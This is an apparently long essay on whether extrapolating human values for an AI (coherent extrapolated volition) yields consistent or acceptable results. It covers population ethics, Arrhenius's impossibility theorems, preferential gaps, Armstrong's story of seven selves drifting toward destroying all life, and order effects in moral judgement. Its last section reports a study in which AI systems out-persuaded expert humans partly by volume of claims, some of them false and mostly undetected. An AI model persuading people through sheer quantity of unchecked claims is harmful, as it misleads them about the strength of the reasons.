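The pizza eater's three preferences are not transitive. She could make them consistent by reversing any one of them, and each reversal would put a different topping first. The money pump gives her a reason to reverse one, but doesn't favor reversing any particular one.

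Consistency also rules out less than it might seem to. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace points out that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility, since the agent might value that exact history of behaviour above every other. The pizza eater could likewise say that pineapple when the alternative was mushrooms is a different dish from pineapple when the alternative was onions. Consistency starts to restrict people when they insist on treating similar cases alike. Most people who think hard about ethics do insist on this, and it can lead them far from the values they started with.

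### From a hundred good lives to a hundred thousand poor ones

The clearest examples come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a life at welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and any life above 0 is worth living. Fred considers a world, A, in which 100 people live at welfare 10.

In a second world, A+, the same 100 people live at 11, and 100 new people live at 1. Everyone in A is better off, and the new people have lives worth living, if only just. Fred judges A+ better than A.

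In a third world, B, all 200 people have a welfare level of 7. Compared with A+, the better-off half lose 4 each and the worse-off half gain 6 each, so total welfare rises from 1,200 to 1,400 and the inequality disappears. Fred judges B better than A+. If "better than" is transitive, B is also better than A.

Fred might be willing to accept that, but he can reason about B in the same way. He can imagine raising the 200 people from 7 to 7.7, adding 200 more at 0.7, and then bringing everyone to 4.9. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare per person by 0.7.

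| Rounds | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 7 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 400 | 4.9 | 1,960 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1.68 | 5,378 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.28 | 28,925 |

After ten rounds, transitivity requires Fred to judge that world Z, with 102,400 people at a welfare level of about 0.28, is better than A. More rounds would bring welfare arbitrarily close to 0. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) paraphrases Parfit's picture of such lives as working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

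Fred, like most people, thinks Z is much worse than A. His judgements now can't all be true, and he can resolve the conflict in four ways.

**He can accept that Z is better.** Total utilitarians, who rank populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, already do. If the extrapolated Fred accepted this, he would want an AI that had to choose between A and Z to bring about Z, and the original Fred would be appalled.

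**He can deny that A+ is better than A.** Under critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level is 3, A is worth 100 × (10 − 3) = 700, and A+ is worth 800 − 200 = 600. B is worth 800, but the next round lowers the value to 760, so the slide stops early. However, this view implies what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding 100 people at welfare 1, whose lives are worth living, counts as a loss of 200, while adding ten people in misery at −10 counts as a loss of only 130, so Fred would have to prefer adding the ten.

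**He can deny that B is better than A+.** Theodore Sider constructed a principle that gives full weight to the best-off person and less and less to each person below. If each person counts half as much as the one above, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one at 13 and one at 5 are worth 13 + 2.5 = 15.5. The principle favours the world with less total welfare and more inequality. Because of results like this, Sider did not recommend it.

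**Fred can deny that "better than" is transitive.** Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested something like this. But Fred would then go in a circle like the pizza eater, paying to exchange Z for A and then accepting each small improvement that led back to Z.

All four options remove the contradiction, so Fred can't choose between them on consistency alone. Yew-Kwang Ng proved a more general version of the conflict in 1989. Spears and Budolfson report in *Repugnant conclusions* that he showed any plausible ranking must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion or violate one of two principles. The first is that adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse if no one else is affected. The second is that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

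Philosophers who have thought about this for decades still disagree. Parfit, in correspondence with Arrhenius, rejected the first principle when the added lives are barely worth living, and said most people find it easy to believe that such additions make things worse. Others accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Extrapolated people might divide in the same way, leaving the AI no agreement to act on.

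### Keeping the strongest judgement

One objection is that Fred can be consistent and still keep the judgement he is surest of. If he is certain that Z is worse than A, he can treat the argument as proof that one of its steps is wrong, even if he can't tell which. Philosophers often do this when an argument leads to an absurd conclusion.

The argument's length gives Fred a reason to doubt its conclusion. Ten rounds contain twenty comparisons. If he is 95% confident in each one, and his chances of error are independent, he should be only about 36% confident that all twenty are right (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If he is 99% confident that Z is worse than A, he should keep that judgement and reject the chain.

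But the comparisons are not really independent, because Fred accepts the tenth addition for the same reason as the first. If he is right once, he is probably right every time. To reject the tenth addition, he would need either to reject the principle altogether, even in cases where he finds it obvious, or to stop at some particular round. Suppose he says adding people improves a world only until welfare falls below 3. This is consistent, but he would have trouble explaining why the threshold is 3 rather than 2.9.

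So a reasoner can protect any single judgement if he is willing to give up other judgements or accept an arbitrary exception. How much Fred's values change depends on what he does when a simple principle conflicts with a strong reaction to a case. He is more likely to end up wanting Z if the people who design the extrapolation give more weight to simple principles, and more likely to stay close to the original Fred, with a long list of exceptions, if they give more weight to his reactions.

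### Why no consistent view keeps everything

Fred might still hope for a better theory that satisfies all his important intuitions about population. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that none exists if those intuitions include five conditions, all of which are weaker than they first appear. Each applies when other things are equal:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
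- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** a slight gain for one person does not always outweigh large gains for others. For some number *n*, it is at least as good to have *n* people with excellent lives as to have *n* people with lives barely worth living and one further person slightly better off.
- **Non-Elitism:** a slight loss for one better-off person can be outweighed if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level as that person.
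- **Weak Non-Sadism:** there is some number of bad lives, at some negative level of welfare, such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** for any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible lives, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

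Weak Quality Addition replaces the usual requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts that conclusion can still refuse to trade a world of excellent lives for one that contains people in agony and a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The proof compares two populations, here called Mixed and Crowd. Mixed contains people with excellent lives and some people with miserable ones. Crowd contains an enormous number of people at the two lowest positive levels of welfare.

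If we replace the miserable people in Mixed with a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, the result is at least as good as Mixed, by Weak Non-Sadism. If we then lower the excellent lives almost to the bottom and slightly raise a far larger number of the worst-off, the result is at least as good as the previous population, by repeated use of Non-Elitism. This final population is Crowd, so Crowd is at least as good as Mixed.

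The second argument starts with Crowd and raises everyone to the third-lowest positive level, which is better by Egalitarian Dominance. Replacing most of these people with a smaller number who have excellent lives is at least as good, by Weak Quality Addition and General Non-Extreme Priority. Replacing the remaining low lives with additional excellent lives and some miserable ones is also at least as good, by repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority. The result is Mixed, so Mixed is better than Crowd, which contradicts the first argument.

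Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false. An anti-realist would say instead that nobody can consistently hold all of them. Either way, however long Fred thinks, his extrapolated self must give up one of the five conditions, give up transitivity, or stop trying to rank populations by how good they are.

Giving up transitivity may not help much. John Broome regards transitivity as part of the meaning of "better than". Arrhenius is inclined to agree, but adds that he can restate the theorem as one about what a person ought to choose, without mentioning transitivity. The contradiction then becomes a moral dilemma in which every available action is forbidden.

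A more promising way to avoid the conflict is to reject the proof's assumption that a finite series of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Philosophers who reject it can hold that some goods are so much better than others that no number of the lesser ones makes up for losing them, and their view can satisfy all five conditions. But nearly every real action has some chance of producing several different populations, and versions of the theorem that compare these chances bring the conflict back without that assumption.

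*Reconstructing Arrhenius* sets out six such theorems. All six rely on Egalitarian Dominance, but their other conditions vary, so someone who avoids one theorem by dropping Non-Elitism, for example, may still face another that does not use it.

People can give up an intuitive principle without being horrified. Fred might drop Non-Elitism without minding and never think of it again. People today don't choose between Mixed and Crowd, but an AI that could decide how many people would ever live, and how well, might face choices of roughly this form. Small differences between theories would then lead to enormous differences in what it did.

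### Preferences with gaps

Another way out for Fred may be to have no preference in some cases. For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers had cited theorems to support the claim that agents pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) went through the cited theorems, found that none supports this claim, and argued that no such theorem exists.

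The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments deal with guaranteed losses, but they constrain a person's degrees of belief, not their preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Some readers replied that the dispute was about terminology, since people had used "coherence theorem" for any result linking the avoidance of self-defeating choices to some kind of consistency. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) gives a small theorem for an artificial setting in which each state and action fully determine the next state, and values attach to the state at a final time. Thornley's objection to completeness matters for Fred whatever people call these results.

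Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not create one. This person has a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Thornley uses this distinction to argue that completeness is not trivial, though it can look that way because a person who faces two options has to do something.

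Gaps in preferences seem to make people exploitable. Suppose the owner of the egg trades it for the album, then pays a dollar to trade the album back for the egg. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they leave her a dollar worse off. Thornley points out that nothing forces her to make the second trade. She can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades she will be offered, this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against a preference.

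The same idea could let Fred avoid accepting Z. He may decide that A+ is neither better nor worse than A, nor exactly as good, because he has no way to weigh creating new people against benefiting existing ones. If he says this about every addition, the chain from A to Z breaks at each round. He can then consistently believe that levelling welfare is an improvement and that Z is worse than A. If he does start moving from A towards Z, his policy will stop him before he reaches anything worse than the A he gave up.

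Arrhenius recognised that his 2000 theorem would not work without completeness. He doubted that rejecting completeness was a satisfactory escape for people who care only about welfare, since they would need a reason based on welfare for calling two populations incomparable. He found it more plausible for people who also value other things, such as liberty. His 2011 theorem does not assume completeness, so rejecting it is no longer enough to escape. Fred can still use gaps, but he must then deny one of the five conditions outright, for example by saying that the excellent lives in Weak Quality Addition are merely not worse than the alternative.

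Fred can therefore keep more of his present judgements if his ranking has gaps than if it is complete. But his extrapolated self would then have no wish about many large questions, perhaps including whether new people should exist at all, and so could not guide an AI on them. Designers who wanted an answer to every question would have to fill the gaps for him.

### When an inconsistent agent has reason to change

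Thornley doubts that good reasoners must have complete preferences. Grace asks a more basic question, which is why an inconsistent agent would become more consistent at all. AI Impacts lists conditions that would, roughly, have to hold before a coherence argument changed anyone. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely losses must be large enough to matter. The agent must also see those losses as a reason to become consistent and be able to change its own preferences.

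People need not see their losses as a reason to become consistent. The pizza eater lost a penny through three trades that she regarded as improvements or as worth the price. She could conclude that her preferences need fixing, or that a penny is a fair price for three improvements. She would prefer the first conclusion only if she already cared about consistency.

Extrapolation meets some of these conditions almost by definition. The extrapolated Fred knows more and thinks faster, so he will notice conflicts that the original Fred missed, and the process exists to revise his values. But nobody is using him as a money pump, so his motive to become consistent has to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the part of the CEV formula about being "more the people we wished we were". The extrapolation therefore makes Fred more consistent if he wishes he were, but the formula does not clearly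 require this if he has never cared about consistency. Even so, Yudkowsky's rule that muddle weakens a person's wishes gives inconsistent people less influence.

Grace also expects reform to be modest. If a creature will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, removing the inconsistency will probably leave it valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. On her view, reformed agents tend to resemble their earlier selves but are less conflicted.

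This is reassuring about many conflicts, probably including most of Fred's. He could settle how much he cares about punctuality without horrifying anyone. But the balls are an easy case, because any price between ten and fifteen is close to what the creature already wanted. In the population example, every available way to resolve the conflict overturns something Fred firmly believes, and there is no middle option. Values are more likely to change a lot when strong commitments conflict and when the person wants a single principle to cover both everyday and extreme cases.

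### A morality that nobody can complete

Richard Ngo thinks human morality is full of conflicts of this harder type. In *Arguments for moral indefinability* he proposes, with only moderate confidence in the details, that no simple, precise and non-arbitrary ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma. People would eventually have to accept a theory with gaps, with claims that can't be made precise, or with arbitrary limits on where its principles apply. For example, one set of principles might apply when fewer than some number of lives are at stake, and a different set above that number.

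Ngo's main reason is that moral intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in small groups, under many selection pressures that sometimes conflicted. They were never a complete procedure for making decisions, so nobody should expect principles drawn from them to give sensible answers about billions of people or hypothetical cases with extreme trade-offs. Many moral concepts also have vague boundaries. People know roughly what a table is without being able to say exactly when a flat rock on stilts becomes one, and Ngo doubts that anyone will find precise criteria for contentment or boredom either.

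Street used a similar history to cast doubt on moral realism. Ngo uses it to explain why people's moral judgements are inconsistent with each other. That inconsistency would be a problem for extrapolation whether or not the judgements were true.

Ngo objects to the hope of making morality precise by asking what our idealised selves would believe. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he doubts that there is a single standard way to idealise a person. Even if there were one, the idealised self would still have to decide whether to make morality precise, and might read Ngo's arguments and decide that ethics does not need completing. An extrapolated Fred might therefore have the same conflicts as the original Fred and no wish to resolve them.

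Ngo sees no principled reason to think ethics can be completed, except by raising future generations without the intuitions that stand in the way, a thought he calls horrifying. Extrapolation could produce consistency in a similar way. If Fred's attachment to his daughter conflicted with his other principles, extrapolation could resolve the conflict by removing the attachment, and the extrapolated Fred would not see that anything was missing.

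Ngo thinks most people should give much more weight to utilitarian ideas, including the enormous value of the far future, because rejecting those ideas altogether would mean sacrificing their intuitions even more. But he objects to following any precise version of them to its extreme. For example, a strict hedonic utilitarian would kill everyone who was not maximally happy if they could be replaced by people who were. Ngo would rather move towards "lots of good things" without trying to find the exact maximum.

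Moral realists have more reason to resist Ngo's view, as he accepts. If there is a complete moral truth, conflicts between human intuitions show only that some of those intuitions are wrong. Ngo suspects that the underlying disagreement is about whether moral claims are more like facts or more like tastes. If they are more like tastes, there is less reason to expect a simple theory to capture them, just as nobody expects one to specify exactly which foods a person enjoys.

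### Must anyone accept a clever argument?

People on an online forum have argued over whether CEV obliges people to accept clever arguments with horrifying conclusions. A critic observed that most people would agree that their moral preferences ought to be consistent. Most would also say that torturing their families is wrong, and few would rank consistency above that. So if someone proved that Fred's principles required the torture of his daughter, his other intuitions would give him no reason to accept that conclusion.

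The critic also argued that it would be circular to defend CEV by saying that people would value consistency more if they thought about it longer. That defense assumes that what people would conclude after long thought has special authority, which is the point in dispute. A blunter position quoted in the debate is that if a philosopher derives something terrible from your axioms, you should refuse to do it and find other axioms.

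A defender of CEV answered that extrapolation should include only the steps towards consistency that a person endorses. Preferences need some minimal consistency to mean anything, since a person who wants a door both open and shut has not told anyone what to do. Beyond that minimum, the defender would start with changes that look good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and move very cautiously to changes that are harder to reverse or more controversial. Someone who did this could reject a clever argument for a horrifying conclusion, and the defender thought that would be wise.

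On this account, Fred does not have to accept Z just because he can't find the mistake in the argument for it. The critic objected to treating the procedure's output as what is really right or valuable, but not to using the procedure as a practical compromise that many people could support.

The defence depends on who approves each step. If the original Fred must approve them all, he is protected against an argument that asks him to abandon his strongest convictions at once. But if each new version of Fred approves the next step, his standards may have changed by the time he hears the argument for Z again. The defender expected even the most cautious procedure to leave people extremely different from how they started.

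## How repeated revision can end far from its start

If each new version of Fred decides how to revise himself next, the original Fred has a direct say only in the first revision. Stuart Armstrong's main objection to CEV starts from this point. He sees no reason to trust even his own extrapolated volition, and he tells a story in which seven successive versions of himself go from wanting to be kinder to planning to destroy all life.

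### Seven Armstrongs

Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other humans more. This is a wish about his own desires, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to grant such wishes.

Armstrong 2 still wants to be more altruistic, but he now judges from a more altruistic starting point. He turns himself into a perfectly altruistic utilitarian towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 1's wishes did not require this, since a man can care more about strangers without caring about them as much as he cares about his family. One reader noted that even if giving to charity turned out to be easy and enjoyable, that would not mean he should value all humans equally.

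Armstrong 3 wonders why he should value humans more than animals and, to be consistent, decides to extend his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. But he may have failed to notice a relevant difference, for example that some creatures are more sentient than others.

Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has clearly defined sentience, so he extends his altruism to all living things. This is bad reasoning, because a toddler is not an adult even though there is no exact moment at which a child becomes one. A reader suggested that a better reasoner would have looked for a way to value each creature by degree.

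Armstrong 5 makes the same mistake about the boundary between living and non-living things, which viruses blur. He decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and beauty. This is also circular, because resolving to value whatever is valuable doesn't help him decide what to include.

Armstrong 6 reasons that anything could seem beautiful to someone, so he makes himself value everything. But the fact that someone could admire a particular rock does not give Armstrong 6 a reason to admire it.

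Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He concludes that he should try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in permanent stasis. Readers objected that he also values living things, and that valuing everything does not mean valuing everything equally. One added that life contains genetic information that would take billions of years to evolve again, so confining life to its home planet would make more sense.

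Even so, the last step may be better reasoned than the ones before it, and Armstrong 7's plan could follow correctly from values he acquired by mistake. If he values rocks almost as much as organisms, and organisms would otherwise keep destroying things for billions of years, then destroying life once might preserve more of what he values.

Armstrong meant the sequence as an illustration and claims only that such drift is possible. He thinks he might equally end up completely indifferent, or a negative utilitarian who cares only about reducing suffering, so finding the bad step in one story doesn't remove the problem. One reader imagined showing the story to a young AI as an example of what CEV should avoid. The AI asks which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't smart enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him smarter, and the AI asks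 what rule determines which upgrades are safe. Armstrong's readers disagreed even about this one story, as one rejected the first transition and another rejected the last.

### Why each self can approve while the first objects

Suppose we place the selves on a line, so that the distance between two of them measures how much their values differ. Every self accepts a successor up to one unit away. The first self would accept any later self up to three units away, if asked about him directly. If each successor is one unit further in the same direction, the first self accepts the second, third and fourth selves but rejects the fifth. The seventh is six units away, twice as far as the first will tolerate, even though every self along the way approved of his successor.

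Small losses can also add up quickly. If each revision preserves 95% of what the previous self cared about, and nothing lost comes back, then about 74% remains after six revisions (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74), less than half after fourteen, and about 8% after fifty. The 95% figure is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much of a person's morality survives a revision.

The result depends on the steps staying the same size. If the first revision covers one unit and each later one covers half the distance of the one before, the total never reaches two units (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the first self can accept every successor. If each self instead moves one unit left or right at random, the typical distance from the start still grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching three units after nine steps.

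A wish to be "more altruistic" has no natural stopping point, because it sets no amount that would be enough. Each new version of Armstrong satisfies the previous version's wish and then forms the same wish again. His revisions therefore need not get smaller, though there is some reason to expect that when a person is correcting mistakes, since each correction leaves fewer to make.

A reader contrasted this with reflective equilibrium, in which people may adjust their ideals as well as their ordinary desires. Armstrong 1 could close the gap between the two partly by deciding that he had been asking too much of himself. He would then change less than if he always adjusted his desires to match his ideals.

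### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander tells a related story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. But he accepts the money to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

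Gandhi might be willing to take five of these pills, at $1 million each, but no more. After the fifth, though, a 95% Gandhi decides about the sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is five percentage points less reluctant to kill, the 95% Gandhi will go down to 90%, and so on until, after a hundred pills, he has no reluctance left.

Each pill makes Gandhi worse by the standards he holds when he takes it, and he accepts it because of the money. The Armstrongs think every change is an improvement, so they have no similar warning. Excluding bribes from an extrapolation would stop Gandhi but not Armstrong. It might also be hard to exclude all bribes, because a person can give up one good aim to advance another. Fred might accept slightly less tenderness towards his daughter if it made him better at helping thousands of other children.

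Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a boundary beforehand and bind himself to it. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. The 95% Gandhi would prefer to draw the line at 90%, so the arrangement has to restrain someone who no longer agrees with it. Gandhi could also foresee this, treat taking the first pill as choosing the whole series, and refuse it. He would be safe, but he would turn down $1 million to avoid a change that might not affect his behaviour.

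### Do the replies to Armstrong work?

Armstrong's readers replied that extrapolation makes people smarter at each stage, so if Armstrong 1 can see that "value all worthwhile things" is circular, Armstrong 5 should see it sooner. This is a good answer to the story as written, because better reasoning would also prevent the mistakes about blurred boundaries.

A sequence without these mistakes could still end far from its start. Suppose Armstrong 4 values creatures in proportion to their sentience and decides that an insect has a millionth as much as a human. If there are a billion insects for every human, insects together count a thousand times as much as humanity, and he might want to spend nearly all the world's resources on them. Armstrong 1 could find this as horrifying as the world of rocks. He could dispute the estimates or the assumption that sentience adds up, but the reasoning has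 no circular step for a smarter self to remove.

Another reader compared Armstrong to an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to support rights for Black people because the same reasons would also justify rights for women. If people could reject an argument just because they disliked where it led, they would have blocked much moral progress. Someone else imagined children who are dismayed to learn that they will come to care more about work and less about play.

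The eighteenth-century man shows that disliking an endpoint can be a bad guide to whether it is right, but that doesn't make the endpoint of a series of revisions right. People today approve of the changes that produced their own values, but Armstrong 7 would also see his history as progress. The reader thought that the man objected to women's rights because he had a false picture of the world, and correcting his factual beliefs might have changed his mind. No similar factual discovery leads Armstrong to value rocks. Armstrong replied to the example of the children by saying that he and his colleagues were considering whether it would be right to create beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences, so he did not treat growing up as obviously good in every respect.

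A third reply is that Armstrong has confused CEV with a different procedure, in which a powerful intelligence carries out too literally what people now think they want, such as "more altruism". On this reply, CEV would work out what people would want if they were wiser. A wiser Armstrong would understand that his wish to be altruistic was really a concern for people who could benefit from his help, so he would have no reason to extend it to rocks.

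This deals with the slogan, but Armstrong answered that the formula also includes what we would want if we were more the people we wanted to be. The process could follow the original Armstrong's idea of a better person, but that idea may contain his confusions. To follow a wiser Armstrong's idea instead, someone would first have to decide which changes make him wiser. Having the original Armstrong approve every revision would avoid relying on later selves, but it could also preserve his prejudices.

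Armstrong gives Armstrong 7's values no special credit for having developed from his own, because he thinks torture could make him accept any values. An imaginary objector says the seven stages are different because they follow a path Armstrong would choose. Armstrong answers that he must choose a different path now that he knows where this one leads. Becoming more altruistic, changing his own motives and learning more all sound good to him, and he isn't sure which to give up.

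### When the order of arguments decides the result

The Armstrongs follow only one path, but a person could revise their values in many orders. In 2008 a commenter called Marcello raised this problem in response to Yudkowsky's writing on metaethics. Accidents such as a person's mood when they hear an argument could influence which arguments they come to trust. Small differences at the start might then lead to very different values, so Marcello saw no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent.

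One of Armstrong's readers said that a hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about others, while a hundred stories about people mistreating each other might make him care less. No human brain can hold all the facts about the universe, so an AI would have to choose which ones to give him and in what order.

The order in which Fred hears the stories may still matter after he has heard them all, because his early conclusions may affect how he judges later evidence. Order wouldn't matter if each story moved him by a fixed amount. Pólya's urn is a simple mathematical model of this effect. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps doing this forever. The proportion of red balls always settles to a limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If each argument Fred accepts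 makes similar arguments more convincing, he might reach a stable view that depends mostly on what he happened to hear first.

Yudkowsky answered Marcello with his rule that the AI should act only where there is coherence. This would stop it from treating an accident of Fred's education as his considered wish, but might leave it little to do. Another participant in the debate was willing to accept a random result. He imagined a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano living together comfortably and immortally until a large supermajority agreed on a plan. Small differences in the arrangement might lead to different plans, but he expected a random one of these plans to be pretty good. His answer works if all the likely endpoints are acceptable, which Armstrong doubts.

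Armstrong's readers also discussed what it would mean if many starting points led to only a few endpoints. One thought the process would then determine the outcome more than people's initial values did. Another suggested it might mean that morality was objective. Armstrong replied that if ten trillion moral starting points led to a thousand endpoints, moral realism would certainly be wrong and the process would clearly be flawed. A critic asked why, since most searches for a good solution have far fewer acceptable endpoints than starting points.

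The critic is right that the numbers prove little. On average, ten billion starting points would lead to each endpoint. This could happen because the process removed ten billion sets of errors or because it kept leading people into the same trap. A realist could also say that one endpoint was true and the other 999 were mistakes. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how the process changed people's minds.

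### Is any idealisation privileged?

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that there is probably no single correct way of idealising a person that would make the other paths errors. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it, which is close to Arbital's account of "right".

Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in one place in its design. They could make the robot more intelligent and better informed, then check that its goal hadn't changed. People's values aren't written down in any one place. On the view Carlsmith is examining, idealisation turns a person's jumble of desires and habits into values, so designers can't test an idealisation procedure by checking whether it preserves the values the person already has. They also can't test it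 against an independent moral truth, because on this view there isn't one.

Designers could try to specify the procedure without relying on anyone's attitudes, for instance by giving the person all the information there is. But a being that could hold all this information might be very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, for reasons he can't explain to the present Joe. The present Joe would be happy with puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. More information also wouldn't settle how to weigh intuition against simplicity.

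Carlsmith gives a more ordinary example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Before reading it, he may regard it as brainwashing, but afterwards he will think it showed him a more compelling vision of life. It is unclear whether his idealised self should read it.

The designers may not be able to choose a procedure by asking which one the person now prefers, because the person may have conflicting preferences or prefer a procedure that locks in their present ignorance. If the designers ask which procedure the idealised person would prefer, they first need a way to idealise that person. They also can't rely on the resulting person's approval, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

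Carlsmith admits that different procedures may agree, at least roughly. He doubts that any of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, so he can still call that a mistake. He is also willing to take advice from such selves, but thinks he has to choose how much to defer to them.

His argument is a stronger objection to a theory that defines value by idealisation than to CEV. The builders of an AI could use a procedure because it was better than relying on present opinions, without claiming that it was the only correct one. They would have to take responsibility for that choice, which might decide between the puppies and the machines. Moral realists can reply that the best procedure is whichever one most reliably finds the moral truth, but they face Smith's problem of identifying that procedure without already knowing the moral facts.

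### Order effects among philosophers

Marcello's objection depends on the assumption that irrelevant accidents affect moral judgement. They do affect ordinary people's judgements, but experts who reflect carefully might resist them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

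Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. The other was either Push, in which someone can save the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone can save them by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path. The researchers randomised the order of the stories and asked for ratings from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

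Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first, slightly on the good side of the midpoint of 4, and 4.2 when it came second, slightly on the bad side. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. The researchers found no evidence that the effect was smaller among philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave Switch and its companion story the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other.

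The wording of the options also affected participants' choices. They chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all or none. In the first such case they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned how many would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options mentioned how many would be saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

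Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar story, compared with 49 for the other participants, but neither the order effects nor the wording effects were detectably smaller. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed the findings about order.

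These results show that an extrapolation may have order effects even if it starts with thoughtful people. But the extrapolated Fred would have much longer to reflect than a minute or two. He could consider the cases in every order and notice that his answers changed. He would then know that at least one answer was unreliable, though he would still need some way to choose between them.

A chance effect can send Fred down a different path only if it also influences his later judgements, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which philosophers saw cases affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. One principle was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. 62% of philosophers endorsed it after one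 order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no detectable difference. Order shifted philosophers' verdicts on cases in that study, but mostly did not change the principles they might use to judge the next case.

### Winning an argument without having better reasons

If an AI chooses the arguments Fred hears, its skill at persuasion could influence him more than their order. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

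The AI systems changed people's opinions more than any group of humans did. They beat randomly recruited laypeople by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had helped choose the topics, and the researchers had paid them to prepare. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after about eight hours with a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked to canvassers.

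The AI's advantage appears to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

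So if Armstrong 2 could persuade Armstrong 1, that would be weak evidence that Armstrong 2 had better reasons. He might only be faster and have more arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested ordinary people in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The extrapolated Fred could check every claim, and if he also thought faster, it would be harder for an AI to overwhelm him. The experiments also concerned policy opinions and small donations rather than a person's deepest values, and none of the topics was as alien as Armstrong 7's plan.

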